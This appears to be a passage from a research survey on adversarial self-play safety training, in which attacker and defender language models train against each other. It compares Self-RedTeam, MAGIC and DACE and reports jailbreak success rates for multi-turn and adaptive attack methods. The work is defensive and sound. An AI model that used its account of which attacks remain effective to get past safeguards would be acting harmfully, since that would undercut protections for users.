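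By the same argument, a defender at an approximate equilibrium, with exploitability ε, guarantees an expected score of at least −ε against every attacker. This includes an attacker that always sends the same prompt, so the defender's expected score on each prompt is at least −ε. A low average failure rate against the training attacker does not guarantee this. The theorem's guarantee is also only as reliable as the judge, and the training rewards include terms that the theorem leaves out.

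Self-RedTeam made models noticeably safer on fixed tests. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the success rate of one set of disguised harmful requests fell from 86% to 49%. Three existing attack methods that adapt their prompts to the target also succeeded less often against this model. Their success rates fell from 31% to 19% for one, from 56% to 34% for another, and from 88% to 80% for X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation.

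*MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models for the two roles and updates each in turn while keeping the other frozen. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also uses separate models, but their rewards are not exact negatives of each other, so the game is not zero-sum.

An attacker that trains alongside a defender can become a poor test of it. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how MAGIC's attacker did against four models that it had not trained against. Its average success rate was 44% after 150 training steps but only 14% after 300, below the 33% that an untrained attacker achieved. It had come to rely on a few attacks that no longer worked. Defenders can also lose their resistance to old attacks as the attacker moves on to new ones.

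DACE addresses both problems. It sorts attacks into 120 combinations of risk type and style and rewards the attacker for using neglected ones. It also keeps a pool of earlier successful attacks, and the defender continues to train on those that are still likely to work. These additions improved the defender on most tests, and DACE's attacker kept improving against other models.

DACE's evaluation shows that a training opponent can be much weaker than the worst case. When DACE's attackers faced defenders from the same stage of training, their attacks succeeded only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time. Against the 7-billion-parameter defender, the outside method AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 43% of the time, down from 75% against the original model. X-Teaming, counted as successful if any of ten attempts per request worked, succeeded on 79% of harmful requests, down from 95%. DACE's game does not allow attacks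 over several turns, so even reaching its equilibrium would not guarantee safety against them.

Both evaluations rely on existing attack methods and attackers from the training runs. Neither Yu and colleagues nor the Self-RedTeam team trained a new attacker against the finished, frozen defender. Tseng and colleagues did this in Go and found the weaknesses that remained after nine rounds of defence.
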